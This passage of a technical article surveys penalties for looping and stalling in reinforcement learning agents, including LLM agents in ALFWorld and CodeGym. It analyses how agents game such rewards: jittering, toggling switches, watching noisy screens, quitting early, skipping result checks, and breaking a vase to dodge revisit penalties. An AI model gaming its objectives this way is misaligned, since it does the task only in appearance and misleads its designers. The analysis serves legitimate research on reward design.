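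Experiments tested the method on two families of grid worlds with rare rewards. In MiniGrid, the agent might have to find a key, open a door and pick up a ball before it gets any reward. MiniHack is based on the computer game NetHack and offers up to 75 actions. Most of the agents used for comparison earned bonuses for novel or surprising observations. On six MiniGrid tasks without earlier training, the new agent learned much faster than the others on three tasks and struggled on the other three. On MiniHack, it was the only agent that learned to cross a river by pushing boulders into the water, but it failed in a room with more varied contents.

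Each result comes from three runs. Wagner and colleagues measured reward but not how often the agents looped. Their closest evidence about behaviour is a map of the cells visited during the first 10,000 steps of one task. An agent with the cycle penalty found the goal in that time, even with only the largest view, while an agent with a bonus for rarely seen views did not.

### Three detectors in Pokémon Red

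The loops in Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, were positive circuits. They trained agents on the opening of the video game Pokémon Red, and early versions paced between two tiles because each movement earned a small reward. They added three penalties:

- **Visits:** the program counts visits to each tile during an episode. It gives a small penalty above three visits and a larger one above five.
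- **Action patterns:** it searches the last 20 actions for repeats, such as alternating between two buttons. It penalises a repeated pattern and gives a small bonus for breaking out of one.
- **Positions:** it penalises an agent that keeps returning to within a small radius of a recent position.

The visit counter lets the agent cross the same tile a few times without a penalty. The position detector catches an agent that circles without landing on exactly the same tiles. The bonus for breaking a pattern is riskier, because an agent could start patterns just to break them if the bonus exceeded the penalties.

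The agent also sees a "visited mask", an extra image that marks the tiles it has already visited on the current map. In a separate test of the mask, the share of the town explored rose from 12% to 41%, and average visits per tile fell from 4.8 to 3.1. The mask does not show how often the agent visited a tile, so the agent cannot tell whether a visit is its third, which carries no penalty, or its fourth, which does.

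Mudireddy and Patibandla compared 1,000 episodes with the three penalties to 1,000 without them. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. With the penalties, the share of loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. This measure uses the same signals as the penalties, so a large drop would be expected from an agent that has learned to avoid the detectors.

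There is less evidence on task success. After 150,000 steps, the agents left the house in about 65% of episodes. After 500,000 steps, they reached the tall grass in about 60% and won the first battle in about 50%. Mudireddy and Patibandla report no success rates without the loop penalties.

Large penalties made training collapse, so the researchers reduced them about tenfold, to between 0.02 and 0.2. The reward still includes 0.2 for each tile of distance, so even the largest single penalty only just cancels the reward for one step of pacing.

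### Duplicate observations in language-model agents

Dupty and colleagues, whose agents got stuck on failed commands and between the fridge and the microwave, use a simpler rule. Their program works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, it stores the first observation in a memory.
2. After each action, it checks whether the text of the new observation exactly matches one in the memory.
3. If it does, the agent loses λ and the memory stays the same.
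4. If it does not, the program adds the observation to the memory, and the agent neither gains nor loses anything.

The agent also receives a reward for completing the task, and λ is 1/40 of that reward. Looping earned nothing even before the penalty was added, so these loops, unlike the ones in Pokémon, came from failing to find a better policy. The penalty helps by marking wasted steps when the reward for success gives no information about them.

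The rule should also teach the agent to avoid impossible actions, such as taking an object that is not there. This assumes that every failed action produces the same message, as in ALFWorld, which always returns "Nothing happens." The first failure in an episode is then not penalised, because the message is new, but every later one is, even if the agent tries a different impossible action. The argument also assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, so the agent loses little by avoiding it. A failure does reveal that the action is impossible, but here the agent's prompt already lists the actions that are currently possible.

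The total penalty measures how varied an episode was. If an episode contains L observations and D of them are duplicates, the agent has seen L − D different ones and lost λD. For episodes of equal length, the smallest penalty therefore goes with the largest number of different observations. Dupty and colleagues also prove limits on the entropy H of the visits, which is highest when the agent sees every observation equally often:

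log L − ((D + 1)/L) × log(D + 1) ≤ H ≤ log(L − D)

A full ALFWorld episode has 51 observations, so the maximum entropy is 3.93. With 10 duplicates, the entropy lies between 3.41 and 3.71, and with 40 it lies between 0.95 and 2.40. The entropy depends on how the duplicates are spread, so minimising the penalty does not always maximise it.

The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a suitable product. Their main baseline was GiGPO, a method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

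| Measure | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, revisit penalty | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, revisit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 86.7% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| Invalid actions | 4.08% | 2.79% | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| Repetitive actions | 45.31% | 11.53% | 43.25% | 40.83% |

A step counts as repetitive here if its action or observation has occurred before. On WebShop, repetition hardly changed while success rose by 13 percentage points, so fewer repeats can explain little of that gain. The success rates for GiGPO also come from its original paper, not from a run alongside the new agent. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached 95.0% on ALFWorld and 71.2% on WebShop with the same model by changing how training assigns credit to individual steps.

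The result for invalid actions is less certain. When Dupty and colleagues recorded every step of 128 ALFWorld episodes, 2.6% of the penalised agent's actions were invalid, compared with 2.0% for GiGPO. But about a quarter of the penalised agent's invalid actions were exact copies of an earlier failed one, compared with about half for GiGPO. This fits a rule that does not penalise the first failure.

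The best evidence for the penalty comes from two agents with identical settings except for λ, which was 0 for one of them. After 100 training steps, they had these results on ALFWorld scenes they had not seen before:

| Measure | No penalty | Revisit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Invalid actions | 32.2% | 18.1% |
| Different locations visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |

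Each agent was trained only once, but the order of events supports the explanation. By training step 50, repeated observations had fallen to 51.5% with the penalty and 66.1% without it, while both agents succeeded in about 21% of training episodes. The difference in success appeared later. In one episode, both agents picked up a mug that they had to cool. The penalised agent finished in eight steps, while the other received the response "Nothing happens." on 31 of its 50 steps.

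As in Pokémon, the size of the penalty mattered. A penalty per repeat of 1/100 of the success reward had no visible effect, and 1/10 destabilised training. Early in training, an episode can easily contain 30 repeats. At 1/10, these subtract three times the success reward, so even a successful episode would have a negative total. At 1/40, they subtract three quarters of the success reward.

The agent's memory is probably much shorter than the program's. The theory treats all past observations as part of the state, but the prompt includes only the most recent ones. According to *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the usual protocol for these tasks includes the last two steps. An agent with so little history cannot know that it opened the same cupboard ten steps ago. It can still stop repeating a command that has just failed and learn habits that avoid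 revisits, such as searching numbered cupboards in order.

### Fewer loops without more success

A revisit penalty can also teach an agent to give up sooner. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on CodeGym with a penalty for each looping call and no reward for success. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 15.0%, and the average number of steps fell from 15.0 to 6.4. The success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 24.7%.

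The researchers then placed the model at points where the untrained agent had looped. It submitted a final answer 26.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. When the only reward is a penalty, an agent can always avoid further penalties by ending the episode. Agents in ALFWorld can't do this, since their failed episodes ran until the step limit.

Penalising individual steps worked much better than giving one loop-based reward for a whole episode, which left loops in 47.3% of tasks. Blocking repeated calls did not reduce how often the model attempted them. It attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks with the block and 69.8% without it.

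*DeLoop*'s own method trains the model to prefer the first action that broke a loop over the earlier looping call, without using a penalty. This reduced the loop rate to 6.1%, with a success rate of 25.9%. On two larger models, success rose by about seven percentage points. Unlike a penalty alone, the method gives the model an alternative to the repeated call. But it can only use loops that the agent eventually left.

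### Rewarding novelty instead

A designer could give the agent a bonus for each new state instead of a penalty for each old one. As with bonuses for a changed screen, the two differ only by a constant, but that constant matters when the agent can finish early.

In the two-cell world, a bonus of 0.15 for the first visit to B raises the return for endless looping from 2 to 2.15, while the return for finishing at once remains 1. The bonus encourages the agent to visit B but gives it no reason to stop looping afterwards.

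Many novelty bonuses continue after the first visit to a state. One common form is β/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state, so the bonus for the fourth visit is still half that for the first. *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that such agents can bounce back and forth between states that are more novel than the rest. The study tests two corrections: reducing the bonus with each visit to a state in the same episode, or giving it only for the first of those visits. *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar flaw in a first version of its own bonus, which could reward an agent more for lingering in a small area. The final version lowers the reward for lingering.

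Dupty and colleagues prefer the penalty to a novelty bonus because a strong bonus can draw the agent towards observations that are new but irrelevant to its task. Under their rule, the extra term is at most 0, so an agent that completes its task without repeating itself already receives the maximum and gains nothing by exploring further. With a novelty bonus, the agent would give up future bonuses by finishing.

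They did not train an agent with a novelty bonus for comparison, so their preference rests on this argument. Wagner and colleagues' map of visited cells gives a direct comparison, but only for a single task. The argument also assumes that the agent gets nothing from the rest of the reward for reaching new states. In the ring of cells, the agent received learned reward for making the tour, and the penalty did little to stop it.

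Another option is to reward only new information that is relevant. *StepSearch* (2025) trains agents that search for documents. It rewards each search for the information it adds, minus a penalty for redundancy. It measures the added information against documents known to be necessary for the answer, so an irrelevant new page gets no reward. This works only if the designer already has those documents.

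### Deciding whether two observations are the same

Exact text matching works well in ALFWorld because the game builds its messages from fixed templates, so the same situation produces the same words. Dupty and colleagues point out that exact matching needs no threshold and never penalises an observation with new wording. It misses near-duplicates, such as a page that differs only in the time it shows. Two different states can also produce the same text, like the identical doors in the maze, and the agent then incurs a penalty for reaching a new place.

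Wagner and colleagues' table also misses near-duplicates, because it treats a red key and a blue key as unrelated. On larger versions of a MiniGrid task with keys and coloured doors, their agent learned faster than an agent with a novelty bonus when all objects were the same colour, but did worse when the colours varied. In a preliminary test, a neural network trained with the cycle penalty solved a coloured version that the table-based agent could not, presumably because the network learned to ignore the colours.

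On a robot, the distance threshold is harder to choose for this penalty than for the state-difference penalty, because the program compares each new state with every earlier one. On step 50, there are 50 chances of a false match instead of one.

The GiGPO paper suggests comparing learned features when noise makes identical states look different, but looser matching can lower success. Chen and colleagues tested a version of their method that treated two results as the same if they were at least 90% similar. It reduced the loop rate further, from 6.1% to 3.0%, but success fell from 25.9% to 20.0%. A single changed digit in a tool result may be the progress the agent was waiting for, and looser matching can miss it.

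The designer must also decide whether to compare observations, actions or both. Dupty and colleagues' rule penalises any action that leads to a known observation, even if the action is sensible and the agent has never tried it. Chen and colleagues count a loop only when both the call and its result repeat, so checking a value again after it has changed does not count. Zenkri and Brock look only at actions and count any sequence of three or more that occurs twice in a trial. Noisy observations cannot hide such a loop, but the count also includes sequences the agent had good reason to repeat.

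## How these penalties can change the intended task

An agent sometimes has a good reason to stand still or go back. A car waits at a red light, and someone who finds a door locked goes back for the key. If these steps are penalized, a policy that avoids them can earn the most reward even though it does the task worse. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but no potential function can produce such a penalty.

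### Why no potential matches the penalty

Suppose a potential Φ did produce the state-difference penalty. The shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would then have to be −λ for staying and 0 for moving. If the agent stays in s, the next state is also s, so

γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −λ, which gives Φ(s) = λ/(1 − γ)

This value does not depend on s, so every state where the agent can stay has the same potential. A move from one such state to another then earns

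γ × λ/(1 − γ) − λ/(1 − γ) = −λ

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.15, the potential is 1.5 everywhere, so every step earns 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.15. Moving is therefore penalized as much as staying, although it should not be penalized at all. Without discounting, no potential can produce even the penalty for staying, because Φ(s) − Φ(s) is always 0.

In the two-cell world the agent can stay only in A, but the total rewards lead to the same conclusion. Potential-based shaping adds the same total, −Φ(A), to every endless behaviour that starts in A. The state-difference penalty adds −λ/(1 − γ) if the agent stays for ever and 0 if it goes back and forth. A revisit penalty also adds different totals, −λ/(1 − γ) if the agent stays for ever but only −γλ/(1 − γ) if it visits B first, because that first step is not penalised.

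The constant potential acts as a uniform time penalty of λ per step, whatever the agent does. In a task that never ends, it changes no decision. If the task can end, the shaping theorem requires a terminal potential of 0, so the shaping reward on the last step is −λ/(1 − γ). This includes the penalties for all the steps the agent will no longer take. By contrast, an ordinary time penalty stops when the episode ends, so it favours short episodes.

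A penalty is sometimes meant to change the best policy. When a learned reward makes looping the best policy, shaping that preserves the best policies also preserves the loop. A penalty can break a positive-reward loop only because it isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policies, but it may also change decisions that were right.

Skalse and colleagues proved that any penalty that changes the ranking of policies also reverses the order of some pair, even among the policies that are nearly best under the penalised reward. Whether the best policy itself changes depends on the task.

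### A door that opens after a wait

Suppose an agent stands in front of a closed door that opens after three steps of waiting. Walking through it on the fourth step earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can also quit at any time for a reward of 0. There is no learned reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. With a state-difference penalty of λ, waiting for the door returns

0.9³ − λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.9²) = 0.729 − 2.71λ

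Without a penalty, the agent waits and gets a return of 0.729. At λ = 0.2 it still waits, but its return falls to 0.19. Once λ exceeds about 0.27, waiting gives a negative return, so the best policy is to quit immediately. The agent then correctly learns to give up a task it could complete, because the penalty makes completing it worse than quitting.

The largest penalty at which waiting is still worthwhile falls quickly as the wait gets longer:

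| Waiting steps | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.092 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

In the two-cell world, λ had to exceed 0.1 to make staying in A worse than finishing. If the same agent also meets doors that take seven steps to open, and the learned reward at those doors is 0, then at a discount factor of 0.9 any penalty large enough to end the stall also makes the agent give up on the doors.

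### When the best policy stays the same

A designer can rely on the penalty if three premises hold:

- No good policy needs steps with little change, or returns to earlier states.
- The distance between states tracks what matters for the task.
- The penalty is small beside the task reward.

If the first premise holds strictly, the others are not needed for an optimal policy to remain optimal. A penalty can only lower returns, so an optimal policy that never incurs it keeps its full return, and no other policy can overtake it.

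A penalty for lack of change assumes that useful steps produce changes the designer's measure can detect. If coarse image features don't register a peg sliding into its hole, for example, the penalty applies to the robot's most useful steps.

The third premise limits the damage when the first one fails. Let J be a policy's return without the penalty and N its discounted number of penalised steps. If the penalty makes a new policy best in place of the old one, then

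J(new) − λN(new) ≥ J(old) − λN(old)

Rearranging gives

J(old) − J(new) ≤ λ[N(old) − N(new)] ≤ λN(old)

The agent therefore loses at most λN, where N is the number of penalised steps on the old route. For the door, N is 2.71 and quitting loses 0.729, so the agent cannot prefer to quit unless λ is at least 0.27, which matches the direct calculation.

Small penalties can be useful because of the same inequality. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless stall amounts to 10 discounted steps, compared with 2.71 for the wait at the door. A penalty of 0.15 per step therefore lowers the return from the stall by 1.5 but the return from the wait by only about 0.41. The method works best when harmful stalls are long and useful waits are short.

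### Four cases that strain the premises

A car waiting at a red light should stay where it is, so a penalty based on its position violates the first premise. The size of the penalty matters because the alternative to waiting may be a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions to calculate the returns for a car that stayed parked and a car that drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return.

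The other two reward functions failed a stricter test, which finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns. None of the nine required the car to drive more safely than the researchers' rough estimate of how safely a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives in the United States. These results are calculated from the reward functions and do not test stall penalties.

Adding a stall penalty would lower the parked car's return further. Suppose a successful trip returns 1, a crash −9 and staying parked 0. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. If a stall penalty subtracts 1 in total from the parked episode, this threshold falls to 80%, so the acceptable crash rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

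**Holding an object still.** A robot that presses two glued parts together has to keep them motionless while the glue sets. A penalty for moving too little encourages it to shift its grip. The legged robots of Rudin and colleagues also had to stay still at their target. Their reward for being there lasted a full second, because with a shorter one the robots learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The stall penalty does not apply near the target, so it does not discourage this final stop. But the researchers also argue that a robot must be free to slow down or stop in dangerous situations, and their penalty discourages a complete stop far from the target.

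A revisit penalty can discourage an agent from checking its results. A check that confirms the first result produces a duplicate observation, so the penalty applies exactly when the check finds nothing wrong. Suppose the agent is right with probability q, success gives a reward of 1, the penalty is λ, and a check would reveal any mistake in time to correct it. The agent's expected reward is q without a check and 1 − qλ with one, so checking raises the expected reward only if q is below 1/(1 + λ). If the penalty is 1/40 of the success reward, the agent stops checking once it is about 97.6% sure. That may be reasonable for a shopping task, but not where a mistake does serious harm that the reward leaves out.

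Suppose an agent starts at a locked door and the key is five cells away down a dead-end corridor. The agent walks to the key, returns through five cells it has already visited, and opens the door for a reward of 1. If the program compares only positions, then with γ = 0.9 the discounted penalties total 2.42λ and the discounted reward is 0.35. Any λ above about 0.14 therefore makes the total return for the trip negative. If the state also includes whether the agent holds the key, every state on the way back is new and the agent receives no penalty.

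One result suggests that a small revisit penalty need not harm tasks of this kind. In ALFWorld's "Pick Two" tasks, the agent has to put one object in place, find another and return to the same spot. In unseen scenes, Dupty and colleagues' penalised agent completed 87.5% of these tasks, compared with 81.2% for an agent trained with GiGPO and no penalty. A changed room often produces different text, so the agent may have avoided some penalties when it returned. The training algorithms also differed, so the gain may not come from the penalty.

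### Quitting to avoid further penalties

The agent at the door quits because quitting carries no penalty. As with other negative rewards, the best policy is to end the episode if every way of continuing has a lower return than ending it. This is most likely to seem true to the agent early in training, before it has found the goal.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) wanted to see what agents would explore without a task reward, so they avoided this bias by removing the end-of-episode signal. Losing a life in a game then only sent the agent back to the beginning. The agent still learned to avoid losing lives, because the beginning was familiar and earned little curiosity reward.

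The zero point of a novelty score raises the same problem. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, compare each observation with those in the agent's memory. A network estimates a similarity C between 0 and 1, and the agent receives

α(β − C)

Here α sets the size of the reward and β its zero point. With β = 0, the agent could only lose reward, and would lose the most for familiar observations, much as it would under a revisit penalty. With β = 0.5, the agent gains up to 0.5α for new observations and loses up to 0.5α for familiar ones. With β = 1, the reward is never negative.

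Savinov and colleagues found that a value of 0.5 worked well when every episode had the same length, but they preferred 1 when the length could vary. A value of 1 removes the incentive to quit but also gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

### Avoiding the penalty without making progress

An agent that cannot quit may make small movements just to change the state. If the penalty for standing still is λ and the energy penalty for a small movement is e, the agent does better by jittering whenever e is less than λ. Raising λ therefore strengthens the incentive to jitter. This may be harmless in the door example, as long as the door opens regardless, but in the glued-parts example the movement itself ruins the task.

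Toggling a switch avoids the penalty with a larger change. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, had to deal with this problem in a reward for change. Their agent earns

distance between the features of consecutive states / √N

where N counts the visits to the new state in the current episode. They divide by √N so that the agent does not go back and forth between two very different states. In their grid worlds, opening a door earned 0.049 on average, moving forward 0.018 and turning 0.007. Without the division, an agent could collect the largest of these rewards by opening and closing the same door.

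Dividing by √N, where N is the number of visits to the same state, reduces the gain from toggling but does not remove it. Over 100 visits, the factors 1/√N add up to 18.6 instead of 100. The sum keeps growing with further visits, so toggling can still be worthwhile in a long enough episode.

#### The noisy television

An agent can also avoid the penalty by watching something that changes by itself. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. The name comes from work on curiosity, in which an agent earns reward for observations it fails to predict. A television showing random pictures never becomes predictable, so the agent can keep earning reward by watching it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991.

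Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where an agent had to find a goal starting from the room farthest away. When its only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, the agent never got there. When they added a curiosity reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

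Savinov and colleagues saw similar behaviour without a television in agents exploring 3D mazes, whose standard actions included firing a weapon. The curious agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in a way it could not predict well. In a maze without task rewards, it scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, compared with 191 for an agent trained with no curiosity reward.

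Removing the fire action raised the curious agent's score only to 87, compared with 217 for the other agent. The curious agent could still change its view by moving, and the researchers suspect from the videos that it got stuck near walls with varied textures, where moving changed the view most.

Their own method rewards the agent for an observation only if it is many steps away from everything in memory. This measures how hard a state is to reach, which suits exploration better than measuring how different the state looks. A picture taken after a shot is one step from the picture before it, so the agent gets no reward for it. This agent scored 475 with the fire action available.

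Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, ran a test that comes close to the weak point of a state-difference penalty. They gave a simulated car an extra action that froze its true state and returned random numbers as the next observation. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 boxes and measured how many it visited:

| Reward for exploring | Without the extra action | With it |
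|---|---|---|
| Distance between consecutive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Distance to the nearest state in memory | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The reward in the top row is the closest to a state-difference penalty, and the one in the row below it is the closest to a revisit penalty. Under both rewards, the random numbers counted as change even though the car was frozen. In the game Space Invaders, where idle actions showed a random photograph, the method based on consecutive states lost its entire score.

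The last row shows Hou and colleagues' own method, which rewards the agent when its predictions improve. Noise stops producing reward because the agent can't learn to predict it. The drawback is lower coverage when there is no noise.

Visit counts give only partial protection. Raileanu and Rocktäschel modified a grid world by adding a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent chose a certain action. An agent rewarded for rare states then needed more training, probably because each new colour created more rare states. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that agents using random network distillation, a method intended to resist noisy televisions, were still drawn mainly to a screen with an unlimited number of pictures.

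All these experiments used bonuses, so they show the danger for penalties only by analogy. Under a penalty with a fixed threshold, watching a screen earns 0, the same as walking, so the screen lets the agent avoid the penalty but adds no reward. This can still defeat the penalty. If cell A of the two-cell world had a screen and the program compared images, the agent could stand in front of it for ever and collect 0.2 per step, however large λ was. Exact matching of observations has the same weakness, since every random picture is new.

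Comparing true states from the simulator would catch both the frozen car and the agent in front of the screen, but it would not stop an agent from flipping a real switch. With a bonus, a potential could remove the gain from watching. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes using the prediction error itself as the potential, so that the agent gains reward when it turns to the television and loses it when it looks away. These changes cancel, as they do with estimated progress, whereas rewarding the level of prediction error would let the agent accumulate reward by watching.

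### Penalties on side effects

Some designers penalise an agent for changing too much. Their concern is side effects, such as a robot that knocks over a vase on the way to its goal. Relative reachability is one measure of such effects. It compares the current state with a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and computes

average over states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

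R is how easily the agent can reach s from a given state, between 0 and 1. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it costs a lot. Attainable utility preservation instead looks at a set of other goals that the agent might have had. It penalises an action a by the average of

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

where Q is the return the agent could expect for one of those goals. Gains in ability cost as much as losses.

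When the baseline is doing nothing, inaction incurs no penalty under either measure. If the side-effect penalty is large compared with the task reward, the best policy may be to do nothing. A state-difference penalty applies to inaction, so an agent with both penalties can lose reward whether or not it acts.

The door shows how the two interact. Suppose the agent can also break the door and walk through at once, for a task reward of 1 and a side-effect penalty of μ. Waiting is better than breaking the door if

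0.729 − 2.71λ > 1 − μ

Without a stall penalty, μ has to exceed 0.27 to protect the door. With a stall penalty of λ = 0.15, μ has to exceed 0.68, more than twice as much. If the designer sets λ to 0.3 and μ to 1.1, the agent loses reward whichever way it goes through the door, so it quits.

When an agent has nothing useful to do, the two penalties together favour pointless activity that it can undo. Switching a lamp on and off changes the state, so it avoids the state-difference penalty. It also leaves every state reachable, so relative reachability is unaffected, at least if the measure ignores how many steps it takes to return to a state.

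A revisit penalty conflicts with side-effect penalties more directly. Suppose an agent has visited all 20 cells of a room that contains a vase, and still has many steps left. Every further move incurs a penalty of λ. If the program includes the vase in the state, breaking the vase makes all 20 cells count as new. The agent can then avoid up to 20λ in revisit penalties, just as holding the key removed the penalty for the way back. To deter the agent from breaking the vase, the side-effect penalty would have to be larger than the revisit penalties avoided.

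Neither penalty measures whether a change is good for the task. Raileanu and Rocktäschel, who propose a reward for change, leave the problem of distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work. Knox and colleagues similarly say that penalties on impact share potential problems with reward shaping.

### Which harms experiments have shown

Three kinds of harm have appeared in experiments with these penalties. Chen and colleagues' tool-using agent gave up early. Panagopoulos and colleagues' interviewing agent performed worse when stalling had no other consequence. Large revisit penalties destabilised training in Pokémon Red and ALFWorld.

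The evidence on changing screens, firing and toggling comes from rewards for novelty or change. These rewards are closely related to the penalties, but most of them grew with the size of the change or surprise, which makes a noisy screen more attractive to the agent than it would be under a fixed penalty.

The examples of the red light, the key, the repeated check and the conflict with side-effect penalties are derived from stated rewards. They show the best policy under those rewards, but not how often trained agents learn it. An agent may never discover that breaking a vase makes cells it has already visited count as new. Better training makes such a discovery more likely, so a penalty that was harmless for a weak agent may be harmful for a stronger one.

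### Ways to limit the distortion

The simplest fix for the case of the motionless object is to apply the penalty only far from the goal. Rudin and colleagues apply theirs only beyond half a metre, the same distance within which they count an episode as successful, so a robot that has done its task can rest. This fix requires a usable measure of distance to the goal, which agents that repair software or search for documents usually lack. It also still penalizes waits along the way, such as at a red light, and allows a robot to stall just inside the limit if the learned reward is positive there.

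If the penalty distorts the final policy, the designer can fade it out during training. Rudin and colleagues did this with a different reward, for moving towards the target, removing it once the task reward reached half its maximum. They kept the stall penalty throughout training, and the incentive to delay walking also remained.

Knox and colleagues suggest a temporary change to the reward for a related problem in driving. A large collision penalty can teach an agent early in training never to move, so training could start with a small penalty and gradually raise it to its true value. Once the penalty reaches that value, the original reward determines the best policy again. A stall penalty could also be temporary, but fading it out is safe only if the original reward is sound. In the two-cell world, staying in A would return 2 again once the penalty was gone, and further training could bring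 the stall back. Fading out the penalty therefore suits loops that earn nothing, where the agent only needs help finding a better policy.

Another option is to exempt a special "wait" action from the penalty. The agent at the door could then wait freely, but so could the agent in cell A, which would collect its 0.2 per step forever. Allowing only three free waits reduces the problem. The agent in A would use all three and then finish, for a return of 0.2 × 2.71 + 0.729 = 1.27, compared with 1 for finishing at once. The designer has to know how long useful waits last, or write a rule for when waiting is allowed. Such a rule is easy to write for a red light, but harder for a web page, because a slow page may look the same as a broken one.

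A uniform time penalty applies equally to waiting and moving, so it gives the agent no reason to jitter, toggle or watch a screen instead of standing still. But it also applies to useful steps, so the agent quits sooner. With a penalty of k on each of the four steps, the return for the door is 0.729 − 3.44k, and quitting for 0 is better once k exceeds about 0.21.

The designer can counter this by penalizing quitting as if the agent had waited forever, which gives a penalty of k/(1 − γ). At k = 0.3, quitting then returns −3 and going through the door returns −0.30, so the agent waits. This penalty must not apply to success, so the designer needs a reliable way to tell success from quitting. The penalty also removes the agent's reason to give up on an impossible task, and continuing to try wastes time and may be unsafe on a robot.

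When a positive circuit keeps the agent in a loop, repairing the learned reward addresses the cause. The designer can reward the change in estimated progress instead of its level, or collect new comparisons that include the loop. In the two-cell world, if staying and moving were correctly scored at 0, finishing would be the best policy even without a penalty, and the agent at the door would lose nothing by waiting. Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their theorem, that learned rewards may be better treated as aids to training than as specifications to optimise.

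Repairing the reward model takes more work than adding a penalty. Someone has to find the loop, label examples of it and check that the new reward model does not create another. Repair also does not help when an agent loops without earning any reward, as in ALFWorld. In that case a small penalty may still work better, because it does not have to outweigh a mistaken reward.
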